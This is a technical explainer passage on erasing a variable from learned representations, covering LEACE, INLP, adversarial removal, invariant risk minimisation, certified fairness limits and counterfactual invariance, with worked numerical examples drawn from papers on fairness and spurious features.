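*LEACE* gives a two-dimensional example. Let R₁ and Z each be −1 or +1, independently and with equal probability, and let R₂ = R₁ + Z. Then m = (0, 0), v = (0, 1), Σ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and Σ⁻¹v = (−1, 1). The fraction equals R₂ − R₁, which is Z, so LEACE subtracts Z from the second coordinate.

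| R | Z | INLP, first round | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | +1 | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Mean projection and LEACE both erase Z and keep R₁, but mean projection moves the points by an average squared distance of 2, compared with 1 for LEACE. After INLP's first round, the group means still differ, and a threshold can classify three of the four points correctly. A second round would remove the only remaining direction.

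The guarantee covers linear classifiers trained with convex losses, but accuracy isn't a convex loss, so a linear rule may still predict Z accurately. Suppose one group sits at 0, while 90% of an equally large second group sits at −1 and the other 10% at 9. Both means are 0, so a linear classifier trained with log loss learns nothing about Z from R. Yet the linear rule "second group if R is below −0.5" is right 95% of the time. The guarantee also applies only to the data used to fit the eraser, and it doesn't cover nonlinear attackers.

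Groups with equal means overall can also differ within a label. *LEACE* erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, and accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised a profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. However, refitting the profession classifier to the erased vectors raised the gap to 0.158.

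He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, show that some such residue is unavoidable. For binary Y and Z, the covariance of R with Z is

(average covariance within each label) + q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(ρ₁ − ρ₀),

where q is the share of examples with Y = 1, μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean representations for the two labels, and ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the shares of each label with Z = 1. If Y and Z are correlated and the labels still have different means, the second part is nonzero. LEACE makes the total zero, so the first part must cancel the second, and R still carries linear information about Z within at least one label.

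A label-conditional version of LEACE removes only the covariance between the representation and Z within each label. In a test on chest X-rays, Y was a collapsed lung and Z was a chest tube. The collapse appeared in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without. After LEACE, attackers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The label-conditional version recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE, with a similar amount of leakage within diagnoses.

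### What perfect erasure costs

*LEACE* conjectures that erasing a variable so that no nonlinear attacker can recover it, without damaging the rest of the representation, is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, R could contain Z in encrypted form. Researchers have since made progress on practical versions of the problem. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) projects the vectors onto fewer dimensions and matches the groups' whole distributions there, but the best number of dimensions depends on the use.

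Akbari and colleagues found that the best earlier erasers left a strong attacker 8 to 14 percentage points above chance on three text datasets. Their method, Obliviator, brought attackers close to chance by repeatedly retraining an encoder to lower HSIC with Z. The loss in task accuracy depended on the language model. When they erased gender from biographies using profession labels, vectors from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model lost much less accuracy than BERT's. Part of the accuracy loss seen after erasure therefore comes from how a model entangles two variables rather than from the variables themselves.

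Another part is unavoidable. The strongest general result is a bound in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025). If the erased vector R′ is independent of Z, then

I(R′; R) = I(R′; R | Z) ≤ H(R | Z).

Erasure must remove at least H(R) − H(R | Z) of the original representation's H(R) bits. This difference equals I(R; Z), all the information R contained about Z. The same argument applied to the label gives I(R′; Y) ≤ H(Y | Z). In the earlier population, where Y and Z agree 90% of the time, at most 0.469 of the label's 1 bit can survive.

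An eraser that uses randomness can reach the first bound in some cases where *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* says that this is impossible. The paper assumes finitely many vectors, none shared between groups, and says that an eraser can reach the bound only if the groups' distributions are relabellings of each other, with the same list of probabilities. That is correct for an eraser with one fixed output per vector. For a counterexample with randomness, let one group take values a and b equally often, and the other take c 90% of the time and d 10%. The eraser sends a to output 1 and d to output 3. It sends b to output 2 with probability 4/5 and otherwise to 3, and c to output 1 with probability 5/9 and otherwise to 2. The outputs then occur 50%, 40% and 10% of the time in both groups, and the group and the output together always identify the original value, so the eraser loses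 no more information than the bound requires.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, combine two of the ideas above. They train a decoder to reconstruct the original vector from R′ and Z, and add an HSIC penalty between R′ and Z. They prove that if reconstruction is perfect and R′ is independent of Z, then R′ retains the maximum possible information about R, which is H(R | Z). They assume that the original vector is a one-to-one function of Z and some other content independent of Z, so a one-to-one mapping can turn each group's distribution into any other's. The method beat Obliviator in their tests without using task labels. However, their theorem describes the ideal solution and does not guarantee that training finds it.

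### One classifier for every domain

For invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which needs domain records but no labels for Z, Arjovsky and colleagues look for a representation on which a single head is the best possible in every training domain d:

minimise over f and c: Σ_d L_d(c∘f), subject to c minimising L_d(c∘f) for every d.

With the usual losses, this means that a given value of R predicts Y equally well everywhere. Solving the problem directly is hard, since each constraint contains an optimisation of its own. The practical version multiplies the model's output score by a dummy number w, fixed at 1, and penalises the slope of each domain's loss with respect to w:

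minimise Σ_d [L_d + λ (∂L_d/∂w)²].

In Colored MNIST, a model that answers by colour with 85% confidence is right 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other. It is overconfident in the first domain and underconfident in the second, so the slopes are +0.087 and −0.087. These cancel in ordinary training on the pooled data, but the IRM penalty squares them, so they add up instead. A model that answers by digit shape with 75% confidence has a slope of zero in both domains and therefore no penalty. Its ordinary loss is higher, however, so it scores better than the colour model under IRM only if λ is above about 19.

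A method might impose any of three conditions: R independent of Z, R independent of Z given Y, or Y independent of the domain given R. The table applies these conditions to three possible representations of Colored MNIST, with colour as Z. The extra column treats the domain, rather than colour, as the variable to hide, as in domain-adversarial training. "Match" means that the image is red and its shape indicates label 1, or that it is green and its shape indicates label 0.

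| What R holds | Independent of colour? | Independent of colour given Y? | Y independent of domain given R? | Independent of domain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit shape | No: points to 1 on 67.5% of red images, 32.5% of green | Yes | Yes: right 75% of the time in both | Yes |
| Colour | No | No | No: right 80% and 90% of the time | Yes: half the images are red in both |
| Whether shape and colour match | Yes: 67.5% match for either colour | No: with Y = 1, 75% of red images match, 25% of green | Yes: Y = 1 half the time in both | No: 65% and 70% match |

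Shape, the useful representation, fails the first condition but meets the other two. The match feature meets the first and third conditions but fails the second, and by itself it carries no information about the label. So neither independence nor IRM's condition guarantees a useful representation. Hiding the domain would not remove colour here, because colour alone does not indicate which domain an image came from.

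Arjovsky and colleagues also describe a case where matching the representation's distribution across domains removes the wrong feature. In their regression example, the true cause of Y varies more in one domain than in the other. A representation that includes the cause therefore cannot have the same distribution in both, even though the cause is the only input whose relationship with Y is stable.

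The main theoretical objection to IRM is that a few domains rarely contain enough evidence to identify the stable features. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies data with some features whose relation to the label is fixed and others whose relation changes with the domain, assuming unlimited examples from each domain. When the inputs mix these features linearly, a linear IRM solution uses only the stable ones if there are more training domains than dimensions of unstable features. Otherwise, it relies on unstable features. Some predictors that use only unstable features achieve a lower training loss than the best stable predictor.

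With only two training domains, a combination of two unstable features can look stable. Suppose that examples with label 1 have average feature values of (1, 2) in one domain and (2, 1) in the other, that label 0 has the negatives of these, and that the noise is the same throughout. Each feature's usefulness changes between domains, but their sum averages 3 for label 1 in both, so it looks stable. In a new domain where the averages for label 1 are (−1, −1), the sum averages −2 and indicates the wrong label. Photographs probably have far more than two unstable features, and datasets seldom have hundreds of domains.

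For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a predictor can almost minimise IRM's penalised loss and match the ideal stable predictor on nearly all the training data, yet behave like an ordinary ERM model in domains that differ enough from the training ones. If the unstable correlations reverse there, its accuracy is close to zero. The theorem shows only that such a predictor exists, not that gradient descent will find it, but a low IRM loss does not rule it out. Several successors of IRM fail in the same ways, including methods that penalise differences in loss between domains.

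## Does adversarial training remove the variable, and only the variable?

If the adversary predicts Z no better than chance at the end of training, the encoder may have removed Z from the representation R, or it may have kept Z in a form that this adversary can't decode. To check, a developer can freeze the encoder and train a new classifier, the attacker, to predict Z from R. Leakage is the amount by which the attacker's accuracy exceeds chance.

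### A test on tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran this test on tweet encoders. They chose two tasks with no obvious link to demographics. The model predicts whether a tweet contained happy or sad emojis in the sentiment task, and whether it named another user in the mention task. They deleted the emojis and names beforehand. The variable to remove was the race, gender or age of the tweet's author.

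The gender and age labels came from 436 users whose profiles people had checked by hand. The race labels came from an earlier model that estimated race from the author's location and choice of words. Elazar and Goldberg kept tweets that this model had assigned to African-American English or Standard American English with over 80% confidence. These labels are close to dialect labels, so race is unusually easy to predict from the text. Networks trained directly to predict each attribute were 83.9% accurate for race, 67.7% for gender and 64.8% for age.

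The encoder was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The adversary had one hidden layer and was connected to the encoder by gradient reversal. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and trained and tested on the same tweets. Every dataset was split evenly between the two labels and between the two values of Z, and the label and Z were uncorrelated. Guessing is therefore right 50% of the time, and removing Z should in principle not reduce task accuracy.

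| Task | Z | Attacker, encoder trained without adversary | Attacker, encoder trained with adversary | Task accuracy, without and with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

For sentiment and race, the adversary was 49.0% accurate after 50 passes through the training data, so removal looked complete, but the new attacker reached 56.0%. The adversary was also close to 50% in the other three cases. Adversarial training removed more than half of the leakage for sentiment and race, but only about a sixth of the leakage for gender.

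The encoder had not removed Z even from the tweets it trained on. Attackers beat chance on those tweets, with accuracies between 58.1% and 64.3%. Leakage of race was higher on 166,000 tweets that were not used in the adversarial training, where the attacker reached 59.7%.

### Why beating the adversary is not enough

The attacker's advantage over the adversary was that the encoder had stopped changing. Both networks had the same architecture and data, so the attacker didn't succeed by being more powerful.

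In an extreme case, R starts as +1 when Z = 1 and −1 when Z = 0. The adversary learns that positive numbers mean Z = 1. The encoder then swaps the signs, which makes the adversary wrong about every example until it learns the new rule, and the cycle repeats. Averaged over training, the adversary might be right about half the time, even though R always determines Z and an attacker trained on any frozen copy of the encoder would be 100% accurate.

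Real encoders change gradually and in many dimensions, but they can evade an adversary in a similar way. Elazar and Goldberg saw the adversary's accuracy drop early in training and then fluctuate around 50%. They concluded that developers can't trust that accuracy and should always train a separate attacker, preferably on new data.

Rare words may explain part of the leakage. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment and race experiment ten times and collected the tweets that at least nine of the ten attackers classified consistently. The words in these tweets were rarer than those in tweets on which the attackers split evenly. A rare word appears in few training batches, so adversarial training rarely corrects its vector. However, most of the leakage came from the recurrent part of the encoder. The attacker reached 67.8% accuracy on an encoder that combined the recurrent network of an unprotected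 encoder with the word vectors of a protected one, and 59.3% on the opposite combination.

They also tried to strengthen the adversary:

- **A larger hidden layer.** Increasing it from 300 units to as many as 8,000 did not help with sentiment and race. It did lower the gender attacker's accuracy from 58.5% to 55.4%.
- **A larger weight λ on the adversary's loss.** This helped with gender and age, but at λ = 5 the sentiment classifier never learned its task.
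- **Several adversaries at once, each with different starting weights.** Five adversaries lowered the race attacker's accuracy on the sentiment task from 56.0% to 54.8%. With ten, the model could not learn the main task.

Making the adversary deeper or periodically resetting its weights did not improve results further. No setting worked best in every case, and none removed all the leakage.

Race leaked more when it was correlated with sentiment in the training data. Elazar and Goldberg built a dataset in which 80% of positive tweets came from one racial group and 80% of negative tweets came from the other. They trained and tested the attacker on balanced data, so that it could not score well by inferring race from the sentiment encoded in R. The attacker predicted race with 73.5% accuracy without adversarial training, 60.6% with one adversary and 58.6% with five. Larger adversaries did worse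 than the standard one, leaving the attacker's accuracy between 63.8% and 69.4%.

### Do the results replicate?

The gender and age results have held up less well than the race results. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), including Elazar, reran the mention experiments with the original code. On tweets by people absent from the training data, the attackers again beat chance after adversarial training, with 53.7% accuracy for gender and 53.5% for age.

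Barrett and colleagues then applied the same attackers to other collections of tweets, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts. Accuracy was between 48% and 53% in every case except age on blogs, where it was 55.1%. Attackers trained on encoders that had no adversarial training also fell to near chance on the new data. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the attackers had learned patterns specific to one collection of tweets. They also showed 28 people the tweets for which the attackers had predicted the writer's gender most confidently, and these people could not reliably tell whether a man or a woman had written them.

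This is a good reason to doubt that the encoders held a general signal of gender or age. It is weaker evidence that they held no such information about the new texts, because an attacker trained on tweets may fail on hotel reviews even if one trained on hotel reviews would succeed. Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, and they say their results leave open whether adversarial training is a good way to remove bias.

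Newer work on race is consistent with the original results. Akbari and colleagues used tweets from the same source with BERT, a much stronger encoder, and tried several nonlinear attackers on each representation. When BERT was fine-tuned for each task, the best earlier method for removing race still let an attacker predict it at 13 percentage points above chance on the sentiment data and 12 on the mention data. The earlier methods included an adversarial one from 2021, so it left at least that much leakage.

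The same pattern appeared outside text when Moyer and colleagues attacked representations of the Adult income data, although their adversarial runs had trained poorly. Poor training is a common complaint. *BLIND* (2022) reports that adversarial training was too unstable to be practical in early experiments, which is partly why its method for removing bias without demographic labels has no adversary.

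### Limits that hold for every attacker

A failed attack can't prove that Z is gone, because a better attacker might succeed. Some fairness researchers have therefore looked for an upper limit on the accuracy of every possible attacker. Madras and colleagues showed that such a limit also restricts how unfair any yes-or-no classifier built on R can be. If the best attacker is right 60% of the time, averaged over the two groups, the groups' rates of "yes" answers can differ by at most 2 × 60 − 100 = 20 percentage points.

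Finding the best attacker requires the distribution of R in each group, which is intractable to compute for an ordinary neural encoder. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by limiting the number of outputs the encoder can produce. The encoder is a decision tree that sorts people into cells according to their data and gives everyone in a cell the same R. The best attacker predicts the group that is over-represented in each cell, so its accuracy on a sample can be calculated by counting the members of each group in each cell.

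The true proportions may differ from those in the sample. If 300 of 500 sampled people in a cell belong to one group, the true share could plausibly be as high as 64%. The method uses these highest plausible shares to calculate a limit that holds with 95% confidence. It assumes that future data come from the same distribution as the sample, but it assumes nothing about the shape of that distribution or about the classifiers that people later train on R.

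Jovanović and colleagues tested an encoder on a dataset of health records, with age as Z. A classifier trained on the encoder's representation reached 79.3% accuracy, and its rate of positive predictions differed between the age groups by 26.2 percentage points. The certified limit on this difference was 39.1 points. The researchers then trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Some were more unfair than the original, but none exceeded the limit.

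A limit of 39.1 points still allows an attacker to be correct about 70% of the time, so it is far from showing that R contains no information about age. Stricter limits reduce accuracy. For one of the medical conditions predicted from the records, lowering the certified limit from 55 to 12 points reduced accuracy from 74.4% to 69.5%.

In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) aim for a similar guarantee without restricting the encoder to a few outputs. The user chooses the required confidence and the largest acceptable difference between groups. The method trains an encoder on part of the data, trains a separate adversary on the frozen encoder's output, and tests that adversary on the rest of the data. It returns the encoder only if the test shows the difference is within the limit, and otherwise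 reports that it found no solution.

The guarantee assumes the best possible adversary, but in practice the adversary is a network trained in the usual way, so a stronger attacker could exceed the limit. The test is still more reliable than an adversary's score during joint training, because the encoder stays fixed while this adversary learns.

### Leakage among examples with the same label

Even an encoder with no leakage would guarantee less than Elazar and Goldberg claimed. They argue that when the labels and Z are balanced, as in their main datasets, a representation that reveals nothing about Z ensures equalised odds, meaning equal error rates across groups. That does not follow. Suppose all four combinations of Y and Z are equally common, and a classifier predicts 1 at these rates:

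| | Z = 1 | Z = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Y = 1 | 90% | 70% |
| Y = 0 | 10% | 30% |
| Overall | 50% | 50% |

If R is just this prediction, it is independent of Z, so an attacker who sees only R cannot predict Z better than chance. But the classifier is wrong on 10% of the examples with Z = 1 and 30% of those with Z = 0, so an attacker who also knows the label can learn something about Z.

When Y and Z are correlated, chance is also the wrong standard for judging an attacker, because the label alone reveals something about Z. He and colleagues calculate how much. They score attackers by AUROC, the probability that an attacker ranks a random example with Z = 1 above a random example with Z = 0. Guessing scores 0.5. Someone who knows only a binary label can score up to

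½ + ½ |P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) − P(Y = 1 | Z = 0)|.

In the chest X-rays, where a collapsed lung was far more common in images with a chest tube, the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with a score of about 0.88. An attacker that scores higher must be getting information about the tube beyond the diagnosis, but a lower score doesn't rule this out. After erasure with LEACE, for instance, an attacker given only the edited vectors did worse than the diagnosis alone, even though the vectors still leaked information about the tube among images with the same diagnosis.

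In photographs of faces, He and colleagues found the same problem in 85 pairs of attributes, using four vision models. After LEACE, leakage among examples with the same label remained in every model. The gap between this leakage and the overall leakage, measured without conditioning on the label, grew with the correlation between the two attributes. A low overall leakage score is therefore least informative when the variable to remove is strongly correlated with the task label, as spurious features usually are.

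### Removing the wrong feature

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) examined a different failure in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. Adversarial training and iterative null-space projection (INLP) both train a classifier to predict Z and treat whatever it uses as information about Z. If Y and Z are correlated, the classifier may also use task-relevant features.

Their main example has one feature for profession, p, and one for gender, g. The task is to predict profession, and gender is the variable to remove. The following four people illustrate the argument.

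| Person | Profession Y | Gender Z | p | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| D | 0 | 1 | −3 | 3 |

The sign of g always gives the gender, so a classifier can predict gender without p. But ordinary training with log loss, run for long enough, moves a linear classifier toward the maximum-margin solution. This solution places the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest example, and it does not necessarily use the fewest features.

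A classifier that uses only g has A and B at a distance of 1 from its boundary. A classifier with the score (p + 2g)/√5 also classifies all four people correctly, and each of them is 1.34 from its boundary. This is the maximum-margin solution, and it gives profession half as much weight as gender. Kumar and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin classifier gives weight to the task feature whenever that feature separates the examples nearest to the boundary of the clean classifier, which uses only the intended feature. Here those examples are A and B, for whom profession and gender agree.

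INLP removes the direction that the gender classifier uses. In this example, the value in the profession position changes from p to 0.8p − 0.4g, so the score of a profession classifier that relied only on p now depends on gender. For someone with p = 1 and g = 3, the value falls from 1 to −0.4, and a correct prediction becomes wrong. A threshold on the remaining direction still identifies the gender of three of the four people. INLP would therefore run again and remove that direction too, leaving no information about either variable.

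Adversarial training can fail in another way. Suppose the encoder must combine p and g into a single number R, and the adversary predicts gender from the sign of R. The table compares an encoder that uses only profession with one that also uses gender.

| | R = p | R = (2p + g)/√5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.34 |
| B | −1 | −1.34 |
| C | 3 | 1.34 |
| D | −3 | −1.34 |
| Accuracy on profession | 100% | 100% |
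| Adversary's accuracy on gender | 50% | 50% |
| Margin for profession | 1 | 1.34 |

The adversary can't distinguish the encoders, but the one that uses gender has a larger margin on the task, so maximum-margin training selects it. If person A's gender feature changed from 1 to −3 while p stayed the same, R would become negative and the predicted profession would change.

A stronger adversary would not solve the problem in this example. The encoder that uses gender gives A the same value as C, and B the same value as D, so no attacker can do better than guessing. The encoder that uses only profession gives each person a different value, from which a nonlinear attacker could identify everyone's gender. A leakage test would favour the encoder that uses gender.

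Kumar and colleagues prove the general result for a simplified model. A frozen encoder outputs separate features for the task and for Z, each of which predicts its own variable perfectly. Adversarial training can adjust only a linear layer on top of these features, and the head and the adversary are also linear. In this model, an encoder that uses Z can have a larger task margin than one that doesn't, even though the adversary predicts Z equally well from both. With further assumptions about the examples nearest to the boundaries, the encoder that uses Z also scores better on the full adversarial objective.

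Removal should be easier when the features are already separate, so failure in this setting is a serious warning. But the theorem does not cover real adversarial training, which changes the whole encoder. Kumar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments in which they fine-tuned it.

### Experiments with negation, gender and race

The experiments used RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. On MultiNLI, the task was to predict whether one sentence contradicts another, and Z was the presence of a negation word. Two Twitter tasks came from Elazar and Goldberg. One was to predict mention, with gender as Z, and the other was to predict sentiment, with race as Z. Kumar and colleagues also made a synthetic dataset in which the task was to detect a number word and Z was sentence length. For every dataset, they varied how often the label and Z agreed, from 50% (no correlation) upwards.

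To test INLP, they first trained clean classifiers on examples that all had the same value of Z, so that Z could not help with the task. A good removal method should leave such a classifier almost unchanged. On MultiNLI, INLP eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance at every nonzero level of correlation. On the Twitter tasks, accuracy fell below 60%.

Ravfogel and colleagues recommend stopping INLP when task accuracy begins to fall. On the synthetic data, when the label and sentence length agreed 80% of the time, accuracy began to fall after about seven rounds. By then, changing the sentence's length changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP began.

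In most text datasets, researchers can't change Z so easily. Kumar and colleagues therefore proposed a spuriousness score, based on examples that go against the correlation. In MultiNLI, these are contradictions without negation words and non-contradictions with them. The score of a model f is

ψ(f) = |1 − (accuracy of f on these examples) / (accuracy of a clean model on them)|.

If a clean model gets 80% of these examples right and f gets 60%, the score is 0.25. A score of zero means f does as well as the clean model.

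Kumar and colleagues chose the adversary's weight in each case to remove Z as effectively as possible. On MultiNLI, adversarial training gave a lower score than ordinary training at every level of correlation, but still well above zero. On the Twitter tasks, it made no significant difference. On the synthetic data, it gave a nonzero score where ordinary training gave zero.

They then applied adversarial training to an already clean MultiNLI classifier. Its score was low at first but rose at every level of correlation once adversarial training began. They interpret the rise as the classifier starting to use negation, as their theory predicts.

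The score alone can't establish this, because it also rises when a model gets worse at the task for other reasons. If a clean model gets 80% of the examples right, a model that guesses at random would get 50% right and score 0.375, even though it doesn't use Z. On the synthetic data, the score correlated with the direct test of changing sentence length (0.83), so it is a useful indicator. But some of the increase on MultiNLI could come from damage to task features rather than new reliance on negation.

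### Information that is present but not used

Kumar and colleagues also question whether leakage shows that removal has failed, because R can contain information that the classifier head doesn't use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) found clear examples of this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They selected 69,652 training pairs from MultiNLI in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. A model trained on these pairs gains nothing from representing tense, because tense never varies. Yet a new classifier could identify a sentence's tense from one such model's representation with 82.8% accuracy (chance was 50%). The figure was 82.9% for a model trained on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses.

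Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random starting vectors instead, accuracy for the same kind of model fell to 61.4%. That is still above chance, so an encoder can represent a property that its training task did not require.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests whether a model uses a property by removing it from R with INLP and checking whether task accuracy falls. Kumar and colleagues found that INLP also damaged classifiers that had never used Z, so a fall in accuracy is not reliable evidence that a classifier used the removed property.

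Whether leakage counts as a failure depends on who will have access to R. If other people will build on R, as Edwards and Storkey intended, they could train a classifier on whatever information about Z remains, so leakage is a failure even if the original head ignores that information. If only the predictions are released, leakage matters only if they depend on Z. For instance, a representation that holds both p and g reveals gender perfectly, but a head that uses only p makes the same prediction whatever the value of g.

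## Is independence from a feature the same as not responding to it?

Independence is a comparison between groups. A hiring model's prediction is independent of gender if the model recommends men and women at the same rate. Someone who wants the model to ignore gender may instead mean that it should treat each applicant the same way it would have if the applicant's gender had been different. Neither property implies the other.

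Veitch and colleagues call the second property counterfactual invariance. They define it with potential outcomes, the statistician's notation for what would happen to the same unit under different conditions. Let X(z) be the input that would have arisen had Z been z, leaving everything that Z doesn't affect as it was. For a photograph of a duck on a lake, X(water) is the actual picture and X(land) is the picture of the same duck on land. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

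f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values z and z′,

except possibly on a set of examples with probability zero.

The difficulty is that we observe only one potential outcome per unit, as *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) notes. The camera took one picture of the duck, so ordinary data never contain the pairs that the definition compares. Developers often create the missing half with a perturbation test, in which they change one part of the input and check whether the prediction changes. For example, replacing "Mexican" with "Indian" in a review that praises tasty Mexican food should not change the predicted sentiment.

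### Two small examples

*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives an example of a prediction that is independent of a feature Z but not invariant to it. Z and a coin toss are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The prediction is Z XOR the coin, which is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. The four rows below are equally common.

| Z | Coin | Prediction | Prediction had Z been different |
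|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The prediction is 1 half the time for either value of Z, so an adversary that sees only the prediction can't guess Z better than chance. Yet changing Z flips the prediction every time. An experiment that set Z at random would miss this too, because the flips in the two directions cancel out on average. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, raise the same problem for decisions about people, where the average effect can be zero despite strong discrimination against half of them and in favour of the other half. They therefore count a prediction as fair only if it would have been the same for each individual had their protected attribute been different, which is counterfactual invariance applied to fairness.

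Conversely, a classifier can ignore Z and still give answers that are not independent of it. This can happen in the earlier population, where Y and Z agree 90% of the time, if Z does not cause Y. For example, Y might be the kind of bird in a photograph and Z the background. A classifier that looks only at the bird and is always right gives the same answer on any background. But its answers can still be used to predict the background with 90% accuracy, so marginal adversarial training would penalise it.

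A trained model can also have one of these properties without the other. Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, trained a simple word-count model to predict people's occupations from their biographies, then set its weights on a list of gendered words to zero, so that swapping those words could no longer change any prediction. For most occupations, the model still recognised the men and women in that occupation at different rates.

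In a second task, they trained BERT to detect toxic comments. It predicted "toxic" 2.8 percentage points less often for comments about women than for comments about men. But when they edited the comments to change the gender, the versions about women got that prediction 0.9 points more often. The two measures disagreed even about which gender the model was biased against. Balancing the training data by discarding examples narrowed the gap between groups to 1.5 points and widened the gap between edited versions to 1.7. Training on edited copies did the reverse, with gaps of 3.0 and 0.3 points. (Some gap between groups is expected even from a perfect classifier here, because the two groups of comments were not equally toxic.)

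### What a test of independence can establish

Counterfactual invariance does imply some independences. A set of variables S is called a valid adjustment set if, among examples with the same S, Z is as good as randomly assigned. Fawkes and Evans prove that an invariant classifier's predictions are independent of Z given any such S.

The reasoning is short. Among examples with the same S, those with Z = 1 indicate how the predictions for the others would have been distributed had Z been 1 for them too. If the classifier is invariant, those predictions would not have changed, so the two distributions must already be equal. In the bird example, perhaps some photographs come from a wetland and the rest from a forest, and this is the only reason that birds and backgrounds are correlated. Within either place, the classifier's answers should be independent of the background. (Which variables belong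 in S depends on the causal structure of the problem.)

A developer who can defend their choice of S can therefore refute invariance with ordinary data. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) applies this to a well-known case of possible sex discrimination in university admissions. If no hidden factor influences both sex and admission, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, so a difference in admission rates between the sexes is evidence against counterfactual fairness.

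Passing the test is much less informative. If the prediction is yes-or-no, Z has two values, and no third variable influences both, then each example belongs to one of four types, according to how its prediction responds to Z. Fawkes and Evans show that many different mixes of these types fit the same data. Three of these mixes are as follows.

| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
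| Always 1 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Same as Z | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Opposite of Z | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Share predicted 1 when Z = 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted 1 when Z = 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Predictions that flip if Z changes | 0% | 50% | 100% |

World C is the XOR example. All three worlds produce identical data, and mixing them in suitable proportions can give any flip rate from 0% to 100%. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independences, by itself, bounds how often predictions would change, even if more variables and independences are added. Among the discrete models that satisfy the required independences, those with exact invariance have measure zero, so a model picked at random from this group would almost surely not be exactly invariant.

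Their result is about independences alone, and knowing how often the classifier makes each prediction can limit how many predictions could flip when Z changes. If a classifier predicts 1 for only 10% of each group, and nothing confounds Z with the prediction, at most 20% of predictions can flip. This follows from bounds for any binary cause and outcome that Tian and Pearl (2013) derived in *Probabilities of Causation*. They also show that if changing Z from 0 to 1 never changes a prediction from 1 to 0, an assumption called monotonicity, the share of predictions that flip equals the difference between the groups' rates, so equal rates would mean no flips. In the table, monotonicity rules out the "opposite of Z" type, leaving only World A. But adversarial training does nothing to make monotonicity true, because opposite flips that cancel out don't help the adversary.

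This distinction is central to a dispute about fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that any predictor with demographic parity can be trivially modified to be counterfactually fair. Their proof treats the predictor's own output as a hidden trait that Z does not affect, and builds a causal model around it. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that this confuses a mathematical construction with a claim about causes. In other words, the proof shows that World A fits the data, but not that we live in it. Rosenblatt and Witter are open about choosing the causal model themselves, so the proof has a valid reading, but it doesn't establish whether an applicant would have received the same decision if her Z had been different.

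In a numerical version of Silva's counterexample, test scores are normally distributed with a mean of 60 in one group, 70 in the other, and a standard deviation of 10 in both. A predictor that measures each person's distance from their own group's average, in standard deviations, is independent of the group. Someone in the first group who scored 70 gets a value of 1. If being in the second group would have raised everyone's score by exactly 10, she would have scored 80 there and still got 1. If the correlation between a person's two potential scores is only 0.5, her expected score there is 75 and her expected value is 0.5. Nobody has both scores, so the correlation cannot be estimated from data on scores and groups, however much is collected.

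### When Z affects the whole input

Fawkes and Evans also proved that, for almost all discrete causal models, the only invariant functions are functions of variables that Z does not affect.

They give an exception to the "almost all" claim. X is randomly 0 or 1, with 2 added if Z = 1. Z changes X but never changes whether X is odd or even, so a classifier that uses only this property is invariant. The exception is fragile, because the classifier would no longer be exactly invariant if Z added 1 instead of 2 in one case in a million.

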